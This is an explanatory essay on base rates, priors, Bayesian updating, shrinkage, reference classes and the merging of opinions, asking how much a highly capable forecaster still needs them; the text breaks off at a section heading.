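# Base rates and priors in forecasting by highly capable agents

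## Base rates, priors and the question about capable forecasters

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a stated class of past cases, such as the share of new restaurants that closed within three years. Forecasters usually start from a number like this and adjust it for what they know about the specific case. Where no useful record exists, they start from some other probability. Statisticians use "prior" for the probabilities a forecaster assigns before considering a given piece of evidence, whether or not those probabilities come from a frequency.

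Most advice about base rates is meant for human forecasters, and how it applies to a forecaster far more capable than any human is less clear. Such a forecaster might reason so well about each case that past frequencies add nothing. It might have so much data that its starting point stops mattering, or enough power over events to make its forecasts come true. To judge these possibilities, we first need to understand what a base rate does in an ordinary forecast.

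In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year he asked every member to write down how long the team would need to submit a finished draft. Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, recalls that the guesses centred on two years and that nobody went above two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team a little below average in skills and resources. The book took another eight years. (Kahneman calls the closeness of the match a fluke, and says it should not count as evidence for the method.)

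The base rate for a team finishing at all is 60%. Fox's remark about skills and resources is evidence about this particular team and should lower the forecast somewhat. Kahneman advises treating the base rate as the baseline, the prediction one would make knowing only the category, and adjusting from there. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 60% is odds of 1.5, or three to two. The rule then reads:

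posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the forecaster's probability after updating the prior on the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that teams that finish are 0.8 times as likely to look slightly below average as teams that give up. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers the odds that Kahneman's team finishes from 1.5 to 1.2, and the probability from 60% to about 55%.

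Now take much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and apply it to two different priors.

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 10 to 4 | about 71% |

The evidence and the forecaster's skill in reading it are the same in both rows, yet the forecasts differ by 62 percentage points. Skill at interpreting a case improves the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, but a forecaster can't get a probability from that ratio without multiplying it by the prior odds.

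### Where a prior comes from

A forecaster who wants a base rate has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it, and there is usually more than one candidate. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives the example of a publisher forecasting a book's sales. The publisher could compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. The broadest class gives the best estimate of how sales are distributed, but its members may have little in common with the new book. The author's other books are the most natural comparison, but there may be so few that the new book's sales fall outside their range.

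The outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases, also known as reference class forecasting. The inside view is a forecast from the details and causes of the particular case, as when Kahneman's team guessed two years. People now use both terms more loosely. For instance, EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that some writers say "outside view" when they mean taking account of what other people believe. The original sense is the relevant one for base rates.

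Kahneman and Tversky give a recipe for combining the two views when forecasting a quantity such as sales. Suppose an editor's intuitive estimate is that a manuscript will sell 12,000 copies, while books in its category average 4,000. The editor expects to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough measure of how well the editor's estimates track sales. The corrected forecast is the average plus 0.6 of the difference between the editor's estimate and the average, or 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. An editor with perfect foresight would not shrink the estimate at all, while one whose estimates were unrelated to sales should forecast 4,000 copies for every book in the category.

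Kahneman and Tversky explicitly distinguish base rates from priors, though many introductions treat the terms as synonyms. A base rate is a kind of data, whereas something is a prior because of its place in the order in which the forecaster learns things. A doctor may examine a patient, form a view, and only afterwards find out how common the suspected disease is. The base rate is then late evidence, not the doctor's prior. Priors can also come from the symmetry of a die, a physical theory, another forecaster's published odds or a hunch. Some questions have hardly any record to consult. Kahneman and Tversky's example was the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukemia. Anyone who put a probability on that in 1977 had to base it on something other than a count of past leukemia cures.

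Even where a record exists, the raw frequency is not always a sensible forecast. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1956) mentions an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 patients over eight years, none of whom had committed suicide. A forecaster who adopted the observed frequency of zero as a prior could never revise it, because zero odds multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still zero.

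The usual repair is to put a prior on the unknown rate itself. A Beta(a, b) distribution is a convenient choice. It gives each possible rate r a weight proportional to r^(a−1) × (1 − r)^(b−1). The probability of seeing s successes in n trials at that rate is proportional to r^s × (1 − r)^(n−s). Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + n − s in place of b, and its average is the estimate for the next case:

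(a + s) / (a + b + n)

So the prior has the same effect as having already seen a successes and b failures, which is why a and b are called pseudo-counts. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the clinic's record gives 1/5,002, or about 0.02%. A forecaster who initially expected about 1% and used Beta(1, 99) would get 1/5,100, which is practically the same. If the clinic had seen only ten patients, the two forecasters would estimate 8.3% and 0.9%.

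A prior can also take the form of an inductive bias, the machine learning term for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when both fit its data equally well. A learner can have an inductive bias without ever writing down a probability. For example, a learner shown the sequence 2, 4, 8 might predict that 16 comes next, because the numbers double. The formula n² − n + 2 fits the three numbers just as well and gives 14. Nothing in the data favours either answer, so a learner that predicts 16 must have had a preference before seeing the data.

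### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance happen. People are often poorly calibrated. Kahneman and Tversky cite a review of studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range about 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time.

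Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, though. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, penalizes this lack of discrimination. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Always forecasting 20% averages 0.16 in that town, always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 anywhere, and perfect foresight scores 0.

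The Brier score also measures the error caused by a bad prior. If the right probability given the evidence is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The term p(1 − p) remains even for the best possible forecast from that evidence, and (f − p)² is the penalty for stating the wrong number. If the base rate is 1%, the earlier evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a probability of about 9%. A forecaster who starts from even odds instead will say 91%. Their expected score is about 0.75, compared with 0.08 for someone who starts from the base rate, even though both read the evidence correctly.

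### How psychologists came to worry about base rates

The worry first arose over clinical tests. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone. This standard is hard to meet for rare conditions. In his 1955 address, which became the 1956 paper, Meehl worked through an example in which one patient in ten has brain damage, and a test detects 80% of those patients but wrongly flags 15% of the others. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 80/15, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 37% probability of brain damage.

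A valid test can make a clinician's decisions worse, as two more of Meehl's examples show. In the first, a test catches 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else, and again one patient in ten is psychotic. Following the test produces 15 mistakes per 100 patients, while calling nobody psychotic produces 10. In the second, an improved index of schizophrenia catches an extra 20% of cases, but its false alarm rate rises by 5 percentage points. Among 1,000 outpatients, 100 of them schizophrenic, that means 20 more correct detections and 45 more false alarms. Both comparisons treat missed cases and false alarms as equally bad, which Meehl acknowledged may not hold in diagnosis.

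Meehl had complained about how clinicians used tests, and Kahneman and Tversky (1973) turned that complaint into an experimental question about how people predict in general. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, they gave 114 psychology graduate students a personality sketch of "Tom W.", a tidy, rather mechanical and unsociable young man, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The rankings correlated 0.97 with another group's judgments of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field, and −0.65 with a third group's estimates of how many students each field had. More than 95% of the students thought computer science likelier than humanities or education, which was estimated to have about three times as many students. They did so even though they distrusted the sketch, guessing that predictions from the kind of test behind it would be right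 23% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers told participants the base rate. One group read that 100 descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group read that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. For any given description, the odds that it belongs to an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the second group (7/3 divided by 3/7), because the likelihood ratio cancels. A description that warrants an answer of 50% in the first group therefore warrants about 84% in the second. The average answers were 50% and 55%. Participants gave the correct 30% and 70% when they had no description, but they disregarded the base rate when they read one written to contain nothing relevant to the man's profession, and the median answer was 50% in both groups.

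The same pattern appears in problems that don't involve personality. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) studies a problem in which 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. The odds that the cab was green are 15/85 × 80/20, which makes the probability 41%. The median answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy. Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem and use only the top one, so they leave out the base rate because they think they should.

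How general this is remains debatable. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy, that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that they use them more when they have learned them through experience. The engineer and lawyer data fit this view better than their reputation suggests, since the answers did move by a statistically significant 5 points, though this was far less than the rule requires. People probably underweight base rates in many tasks, by an amount that depends heavily on the task.

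These findings had the most practical effect in planning. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view. In 2005 the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting, and planners of a tram line in Edinburgh were the first to use it in project management, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. All of this presents base rates as a remedy for a human failing, and it is disputed whether they are more than that.

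### What changes when the forecaster is highly capable

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in their 1973 paper that statistical theory lets forecasters ignore the base rate only if they expect to be infallible. A highly capable forecaster is an agent, real or hypothetical, that reasons from evidence and finds good plans much better than the best humans do. The nearest real examples are AI forecasting systems, which by 2026 rival the best human forecasters. A highly capable forecaster still has finite evidence, so it is not infallible. If such an agent had looked at Kahneman's textbook project after the first year, it could have learned far more from the two draft chapters than Fox did. But by Kahneman's account, a run of divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises delayed the book, and most of these had not happened yet.

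The definition mentions plans as well as evidence, but predicting whether the textbook gets finished is a different ability from getting it finished. Getting it finished, by hiring writers or persuading the ministry, takes optimisation, which means searching among options for one that scores high on some goal and acting to bring it about. An agent that forecasts a 100% chance of completion and then finishes the book itself earns a perfect Brier score, but that score is no evidence that the agent could have predicted what Kahneman's team would do if left alone.

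Even when prediction is considered separately from steering, the question "does a highly capable forecaster need base rates or priors?" combines three questions that could have different answers.

One question is whether the forecaster must look up frequencies. This is a narrow question, because a forecaster can use frequencies it has learned from experience without consulting a table, as weather forecasters seem to do. Kahneman and Tversky report that when weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's temperature, the actual temperature fell outside them about as often as it should have. They attribute this to forecasters learning the frequencies on the job, since the same patterns of indicators recur and forecasters soon see what followed. Koehler also thought that people can safely ignore base rates in some settings where different sources of information are redundant.

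Another question is whether the forecaster must have a prior at all. This question doesn't depend on frequencies, since a prior can come from other sources. Applying Bayes' rule requires prior odds, but a system can produce probabilities without applying the rule explicitly. The remaining question is whether it could do so without any starting preference, including the kind that leads a learner to continue 2, 4, 8 with 16.

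The last question is whether the choice of prior still changes the forecaster's accuracy. An agent could need a prior and still have so much evidence that any reasonable prior would lead it to nearly the same forecast. Two forecasters with different priors about Meehl's clinic have estimates that differ by a factor of nine after ten patients but agree after 5,000. A more capable forecaster learns more from each patient's file, but some questions will only ever provide ten cases to learn from.

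## Are base rates only a correction for human bias?

Most of the evidence in favour of base rates comes from people who forecast badly without them. It is natural to suspect, then, that base rates only compensate for human failings, and that a forecaster without those failings could drop them. The argument has three premises:

1. Taking the outside view means ignoring evidence about the particular case.
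2. Ignoring evidence improves a forecast only if the forecaster would have misused it.
3. A highly capable forecaster does not misuse evidence.

If all three are true, a highly capable forecaster gains nothing from the outside view.

The first premise closely follows Kahneman and Lovallo's original definition, in which the outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand".

A forecaster who starts from the right prior and applies Bayes' rule correctly never expects a worse Brier score from using more evidence. For example, in a town where it rains on 20% of days, a barometer might sort the days into two equal groups, one with a 5% chance of rain and the other with a 35% chance. Someone who ignores the barometer and always says 20% averages a Brier score of 0.16. Someone who reads it correctly averages about 0.14, while someone who reads it backwards averages about 0.23, which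 is worse than ignoring it.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument grew out of an October 2005 mailing-list debate between the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about whether anyone could take an outside view of when advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that nobody could, because an outside view needs past cases that are close to being independent draws from the same process as the new one. Kahneman's textbook project qualified because its reference class was obvious, and a forecaster could ask an expert what had happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing. Yudkowsky argued that AI had no such class, and that people who looked for one would pick analogies that suited the answer they already had in mind.

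Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of events that the predictor had called unprecedented, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why he had chosen that class over predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson (2005), also in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that a forecaster can analyse any dataset by choosing a family of models, assigning a prior and applying Bayes' rule. He added that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. Only this second defence depends on human failings, so it gives a forecaster with good inside views no reason to change anything.

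Yudkowsky (2010) returned to the subject in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, looking more closely at the psychology experiments. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it 1 day before the deadline. These students would have forecast better by recalling last time and refusing to think any further. Yudkowsky accepted this, because past essays resemble the next essay about as closely as they resemble each other, and because the same records show that the students' plans are unreliable. He objected to people applying the instruction to stop thinking to questions where neither condition holds.

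Yudkowsky's main example was Hanson's projection of future economic growth. Hanson had listed the eras of animal brains, human hunters, farmers and industry, each with a much shorter doubling time than the one before, and extrapolated to a next era in which the economy doubles every week or two. A Less Wrong contributor called taw had placed similar predictions in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, with an alleged success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life. He called this trading of rival classes "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only weak and vague predictions. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum, and thought the real issue was how well grounded each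 side's abstractions were.

The argument that base rates only correct bias appears in the same comments, where a later participant credits it to a user called alexflint. On this account, the inside view is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and the outside view is Bayesian reasoning that discards some evidence to allow for "flawed cognitive machinery". An ideal Bayesian would use all the evidence, so anyone who wants to discard the inside view in a particular case should first show that bias has corrupted it. Another commenter added that the outside view usually makes a weaker claim than the inside view, so a person who combined the two at face value would end up close to the inside view. They argued that advice to stay near the base rate must therefore be advice to distrust one's own reasoning.

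This last point depends on the phrase "at face value". People often claim more confidence than their evidence supports, and a highly capable forecaster presumably would not. But its evidence about a case may still be weak, and a forecaster that knows this will stay near the base rate even if it fully trusts its own reasoning.

Some of what people now call the outside view is only a correction for bias. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, lists eight or so practices that he had heard described by that name. One is to push one's estimate of when advanced AI will arrive later, by an amount chosen on intuition, because one's community tends to expect it early. An unbiased forecaster would not need this adjustment. Kokotajlo distinguishes it from reference class forecasting, which he still recommends. He would like people to stop using the phrase "outside view" and name their method instead.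 A critical review of the post replied that the distinction between inside and outside views was useful and that it was enough to ask people what they meant.

### What training did for human forecasters

If base rates help people only by correcting their mistakes, experiments that teach people to use them should show it. The best data come from the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year volunteers could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour. It covered comparison classes and base rates, averaging several estimates,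 using statistical models, and recognising common biases.

| Year | Forecasters compared | Untrained Brier score | Trained Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 399 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 213 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 233 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

(These are Brier scores in their original form, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. For a yes-or-no question this gives twice the score defined earlier.)

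The improvement was statistically significant every year, though the training was only an hour's reading. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from base rates. In the first year, the researchers gave another 113 people a different module, on building scenarios and questioning assumptions, whose listed steps did not include base rates. That group improved by 11%, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group taught about base rates.

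In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten training principles lay behind each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes had an average standardised Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for trained forecasters' explanations with no box ticked and 0.49 for untrained forecasters. Comparison classes were the only principle significantly linked to better accuracy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, took this as support for using the outside view much more than people naturally would, and a top forecaster he interviewed thought it was perhaps the most important part of the training. But the study did not randomly assign principles to forecasts. Better forecasters may have ticked this box more often, and forecasters may have used comparison classes when they had good ones.

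Kokotajlo also reports that Tetlock, like Kahneman, advises starting from the base rate and adjusting. Under the first premise, the forecaster instead ignores the details of the case altogether.

The researchers at first said that the training corrected cognitive biases and encouraged people to use reference classes (Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the tournament data, separated three ways forecasts can improve: less bias, more information and less noise. In its model, bias is a consistent tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much a forecaster's reading of the evidence varies with what actually happens, and noise is variation in that reading that is unrelated to what happens.

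They compared trained and untrained individuals on 191 questions, using the forecasts they held 30 days before the answer was known. Less noise lowered the untrained group's Brier score by 6.2%, less bias lowered it by 0.8%, and the gain from information was 0.0%. Among people working in teams, the figures were 10.0% for noise, 0.9% for bias and 1.3% for information.

So training seems to have removed errors without making individuals better informed. The 0.8% figure probably understates the importance of bias, because the model treats overconfidence as noise. Someone who neglects base rates typically gives forecasts that are too far from them, and the model would count much of that error as noise too. Satopää and colleagues suggest that anchoring on base rates may have made people's forecasts more stable.

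This gives the bias-correction argument some support, since a forecaster that makes no such errors would have gained little from the training. But that could be because it already uses base rates well.

The same paper gives the example of a forecaster with no bias or noise who estimates the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. With no information about the results, the forecaster says 25%, which is the base rate. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and these forecasts still average 25%. Any calibrated forecaster's predictions must average to the base rate, however much the forecaster knows.

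For a forecaster who has some noise and knows how much, the paper's model gives a correction of the same form as the one for the editor's sales estimate. Write γ for the amount of information and δ for the amount of noise. Once the forecaster has removed any consistent bias, the best estimate is:

base rate + γ/(γ + δ) × (own reading − base rate)

All three quantities are on the model's transformed probability scale. On one set of 140 questions, the estimates for untrained individuals were 0.32 for γ and 1.02 for δ, so the rule keeps about 24% of the distance between their reading and the base rate. For superforecasters, the top 2% of the project's volunteers, it keeps about 68% on the same questions. Better forecasters need to move less towards the base rate, but even the best humans in the tournament should have moved part of the way.

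### Why unbiased estimates still need shrinking

A highly capable forecaster might have almost no noise in its own judgment, but the evidence can still be noisy, and skill at reading evidence doesn't remove that noise.

Suppose a small drug company has tested five drugs and four of them succeeded, a raw success rate of 80%. Suppose also that the true success rates of similar companies follow a Beta(2, 18) distribution, which has an average of 10%. Adding the distribution's pseudo-counts to the company's results gives an estimate of (2 + 4)/(2 + 18 + 5), or 24%.

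The 24% estimate is the average true success rate of all the companies in this group that would get four successes out of five. Only about 2 companies in 1,000 would do that well. Nearly all of them would be fairly good companies that had been lucky, because only about 1 in 26,000 companies in the group has a true rate above 50%. If the next drug has a 24% chance of success, a forecaster who says 80% has an expected Brier score of about 0.50, compared with 0.18 for one who says 24%.

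The raw rate is not biased in the statistician's sense. If the company could test five drugs over and over again, its raw rates would average out to its true rate. The trouble is that any single set of five can be a long way off. Here is the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for three ways of estimating every company's success rate:

| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
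| Each company's raw rate | 13.1 percentage points |
| 10% for every company | 6.5 percentage points |
| Each company's shrunk rate | 5.9 percentage points |

The raw rate is the least accurate of these estimates, even though it is the only one that is unbiased for each company. With only five drugs per company, a forecaster does better using the group's rate alone than the company's own rate alone, and does best by combining the two. Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, and combining the rates, known as shrinkage, adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance.

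The first premise is wrong, at least as a description of how a good forecaster uses base rates. The 24% forecast uses both the company's own results and the record of other companies, while the 80% forecast leaves out the other companies. If we accept the second premise, that ignoring evidence helps only those who would misuse it, then a highly capable forecaster should not ignore frequencies either. The argument does show that an ideal reasoner should never look up the base rate and then refuse to consider any other evidence, which was Yudkowsky's complaint.

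A more capable forecaster would use more evidence than five results. It might study each drug's chemistry and learn as much about the company as 180 further results would reveal. The weight of the group average in its estimate would then fall from 80% to about 10%. This is a good reason to expect base rates to matter less to such a forecaster in cases where it can learn a lot.

### Shrinkage without a known prior

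In the drug example, the forecaster already knew how success rates vary across companies. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinkage can help even without that knowledge.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate k unknown quantities, where k is at least 3, and has one measurement of each. The measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a known variance σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. James and Stein's alternative is to multiply every measurement by the same factor:

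1 − (k − 2)σ²/S

Here S is the sum of the squared measurements. The resulting estimates have a lower total expected squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true quantities are.

The method works because the measurements themselves help show how much of their variation is noise. Errors spread measurements out, so on average S exceeds the sum of the squared true values by kσ². If S is close to what noise alone would produce, most of the differences between the measurements are probably noise, and the formula pulls the estimates strongly towards zero. If S is much larger than that, the factor is close to 1 and the estimates stay close to the measurements.

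With ten quantities and an error variance of 1, the raw measurements have a total expected squared error of 10. If all ten true values are zero, the James-Stein estimates reduce this to 2. If every true value is 1 away from zero, they reduce it to 6.4 or less. The advantage gets smaller as the true values get further from zero, but the expected total never goes above 10. Another version, which works for four or more quantities, shrinks the measurements towards their own average instead of zero. This is close to estimating a base rate from the data and shrinking towards it.

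The theorem applies to a flawless reasoner with noisy measurements just as it does to a careless one. Its guarantee covers only the total error, so an individual estimate can get worse. If a group of companies has one exceptional member and the rest are ordinary, shrinkage will improve the estimates overall but will probably underrate the exceptional one. A forecaster who cares only about that company can't rely on the theorem.

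Statisticians call the general approach partial pooling. It falls between no pooling, which estimates each company's rate from its own results alone, and complete pooling, which gives every company the group average. A hierarchical model sets the degree of pooling by estimating the individual rates and their spread across the group at the same time. It pools heavily if the companies' results differ by no more than chance would produce, and leaves each estimate closer to the company's own record if they differ by much more.

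### Choosing the reference class

Partial pooling still requires someone to decide which companies belong in the group, just as the publisher had to decide which books to compare with a new one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) writes that the probability of an event can change depending on how one classifies it.

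The nineteenth-century logician John Venn described a case in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be accurate, but they support opposite predictions for John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that means finding out what happens to Englishmen with tuberculosis who move to Madeira. If there are no data on them, Reichenbach thought the only thing to do was gather some.

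His advice, like the publisher's comparison with the author's few other books, leaves too few cases for a reliable estimate, and each added feature makes this worse. Suppose a forecaster has records of 1,000 companies and describes each by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it works on cancer or has brought a drug to market before. There are 1,024 possible combinations, so the average combination has less than one company in it. If the true rate in a class is 10%, an estimate from 1,000 independent cases has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and one from 10 cases has a standard error of more than 9. A highly capable forecaster would notice more features than a person would, so it would have even fewer cases to use if it insisted on an exact match.

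Hierarchical models don't require choosing a single class, such as "drug companies" or "cancer drug companies". They estimate a rate for the broad class and use it as the starting point for narrower classes, whose rates are the starting points for individual cases. Suppose that cancer drugs succeeded in 12 out of 40 tests at other companies, and that the drug company from earlier works on cancer. As a rough calculation, give the starting point at each level the weight of 20 cases. The estimate for cancer companies is (2 + 12)/(20 + 40), or about 23%. With a starting point of 23% instead of 10%, the company's four successes out of five give an estimate of about 35% instead of 24%. More tests at other companies with the same success rate would have raised the estimate further.

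This partly settles the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Past cases don't have to be nearly identical to the new one, as Yudkowsky required, because a model can give less weight to cases that resemble it less. With data on hundreds of companies, a forecaster can set those weights by measuring how much companies of different types differ. But Hanson's growth eras offer only three past transitions, which provide very little evidence about how far a fourth might depart from the pattern. The forecaster's prior would largely determine the answer, so Yudkowsky was right to worry about who chooses it and why.

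Better reasoning doesn't remove the need to choose a reference class. Hájek thinks philosophers can dissolve one version of the reference class problem by treating every probability as conditional on something, so that there is no single correct probability to find. He concedes that a practical version remains, since a forecaster must still decide which conditional probability to use. Conditioning on everything known about a case doesn't help much, because a full enough description fits only that case and leaves no others from which to calculate a frequency.

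Nobody could divide an ideal reference class into groups with different rates. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that no one with finite data and computation can find such a class, or even check that they have found it. It argues that when a forecaster makes many predictions at once, statistical methods can keep the problem small across the whole set, although they can't solve it for any individual prediction.

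A forecaster using a hierarchical model still has to choose which features define the classes, how strongly to pool when there are few groups, and what shape the distribution of rates should have. The shape can matter a great deal. The Beta(2, 18) prior gives almost no probability to a company having a true success rate as high as 80%. Suppose another forecaster uses the same prior for 99% of companies but thinks that 1% are exceptional, with rates that follow a Beta(16, 4) distribution and average 80%. The two forecasters' base rates are nearly the same, at 10% and 10.7%. After four successes out of five, the first estimates the company's rate at 24%. The second thinks the company is more likely than not to be exceptional and estimates about 60%.

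Both have used the base rate and applied Bayes' rule correctly, so better reasoning about the five results would not make them agree. They would need the records of hundreds of other companies to find out whether exceptional ones exist.

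## How much evidence it takes to outweigh a prior

With records from enough other drug companies, the two forecasters would come to agree despite their different priors. Under Bayes' rule, enough independent evidence will outweigh almost any prior. Someone who gives a true hypothesis odds of one to a million needs only 20 independent observations, each twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, to reach about even odds. A highly capable forecaster would notice far more evidence than a person does, which suggests another reason it might not need a good prior to reach the right answer.

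This argument assumes that forecasters with different priors converge when they share evidence, and mathematicians have proved a version of this. It also assumes that the forecaster has enough evidence on the questions it faces, which is true of some questions but not others.

### What the merging theorem guarantees

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that forecasters with different priors will end up agreeing under one condition. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarizes the result: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

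Suppose two forecasters watch the same endless series of coin tosses and apply Bayes' rule after each one. They can disagree as much as they like about how probable events are, as long as neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, describe this condition as agreeing "on what events are possible". As the tosses accumulate, the largest gap between the forecasters' probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguishes this from merely learning how biased the coin is, because the forecasters must also come to agree on every event that depends on the remaining tosses, such as whether more than half of them will land heads.

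The QuantEcon online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two forecasters with opposing priors about a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic, with a Beta(1, 8) prior, initially expects heads 11% of the time, and the optimist, with a Beta(8, 1) prior, expects heads 89% of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are about 63.5% and 64.7%, but they still differ by 23 percentage points on some questions, such as whether the long-run share of heads is below about 64%. The merging theorem sets no limit on how long this gap takes to close. By QuantEcon's approximation, it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to one point would take about 340,000 tosses.

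The condition also covers events that depend on the whole infinite sequence, so two forecasters can violate it even if both give some probability to every finite series of outcomes. Suppose one is certain that a coin is fair and the other has a Beta(1, 1) prior on its rate of heads. The first is sure that the share of heads will settle at exactly one half, while the second gives that event zero probability because the prior is spread over a continuum of rates. They will disagree completely about that event forever, although their forecasts for the next toss will become very close if the coin is fair. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary, so forecasters who violate it can't expect their opinions to merge.

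Forecasters who meet the Blackwell-Dubins condition can still move further apart after seeing a limited amount of shared evidence. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* describes two polling experts who do this without either making a mistake. Both learn who has won each party's primary. One thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers that party's chance of winning the election from 42% to 33%. The other thinks it has picked its stronger candidate and raises the chance from 58% to 67%. Nielsen and Stewart also proved that, under a slightly weaker condition, a forecaster must be certain that unlimited evidence will lead to either consensus or polarisation, but need not be certain of consensus.

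Two forecasters who agree may both be wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a Bayesian forecaster's predictions are sure to merge with the truth if the forecaster's prior gives the true process some positive probability, however small. When the possibilities form a continuum, a prior typically gives each one zero probability. This does little harm when estimating a coin's rate of heads, because a forecaster whose prior gives some probability to every range of rates will still converge on the true rate.

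In more complicated problems, a prior that puts some weight near the truth can still give wrong estimates no matter how much evidence arrives. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a forecaster who estimates a quantity from repeated measurements without knowing how the measurement errors are distributed. The forecaster's prior puts some weight near every possible error distribution, yet for some true distributions the estimate never stops moving between two wrong values. This can happen because a hypothesis can resemble the truth in overall shape and still give far too little probability to the values that turn up.

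A Bayesian forecaster would give zero probability to being in one of these situations, so the examples don't contradict Blackwell and Dubins. But they mean that "almost any prior" is too broad once a problem has infinitely many unknowns. A highly capable forecaster would have to choose its prior with some care, because more data might not correct a bad choice.

### Rare, one-off and changing events

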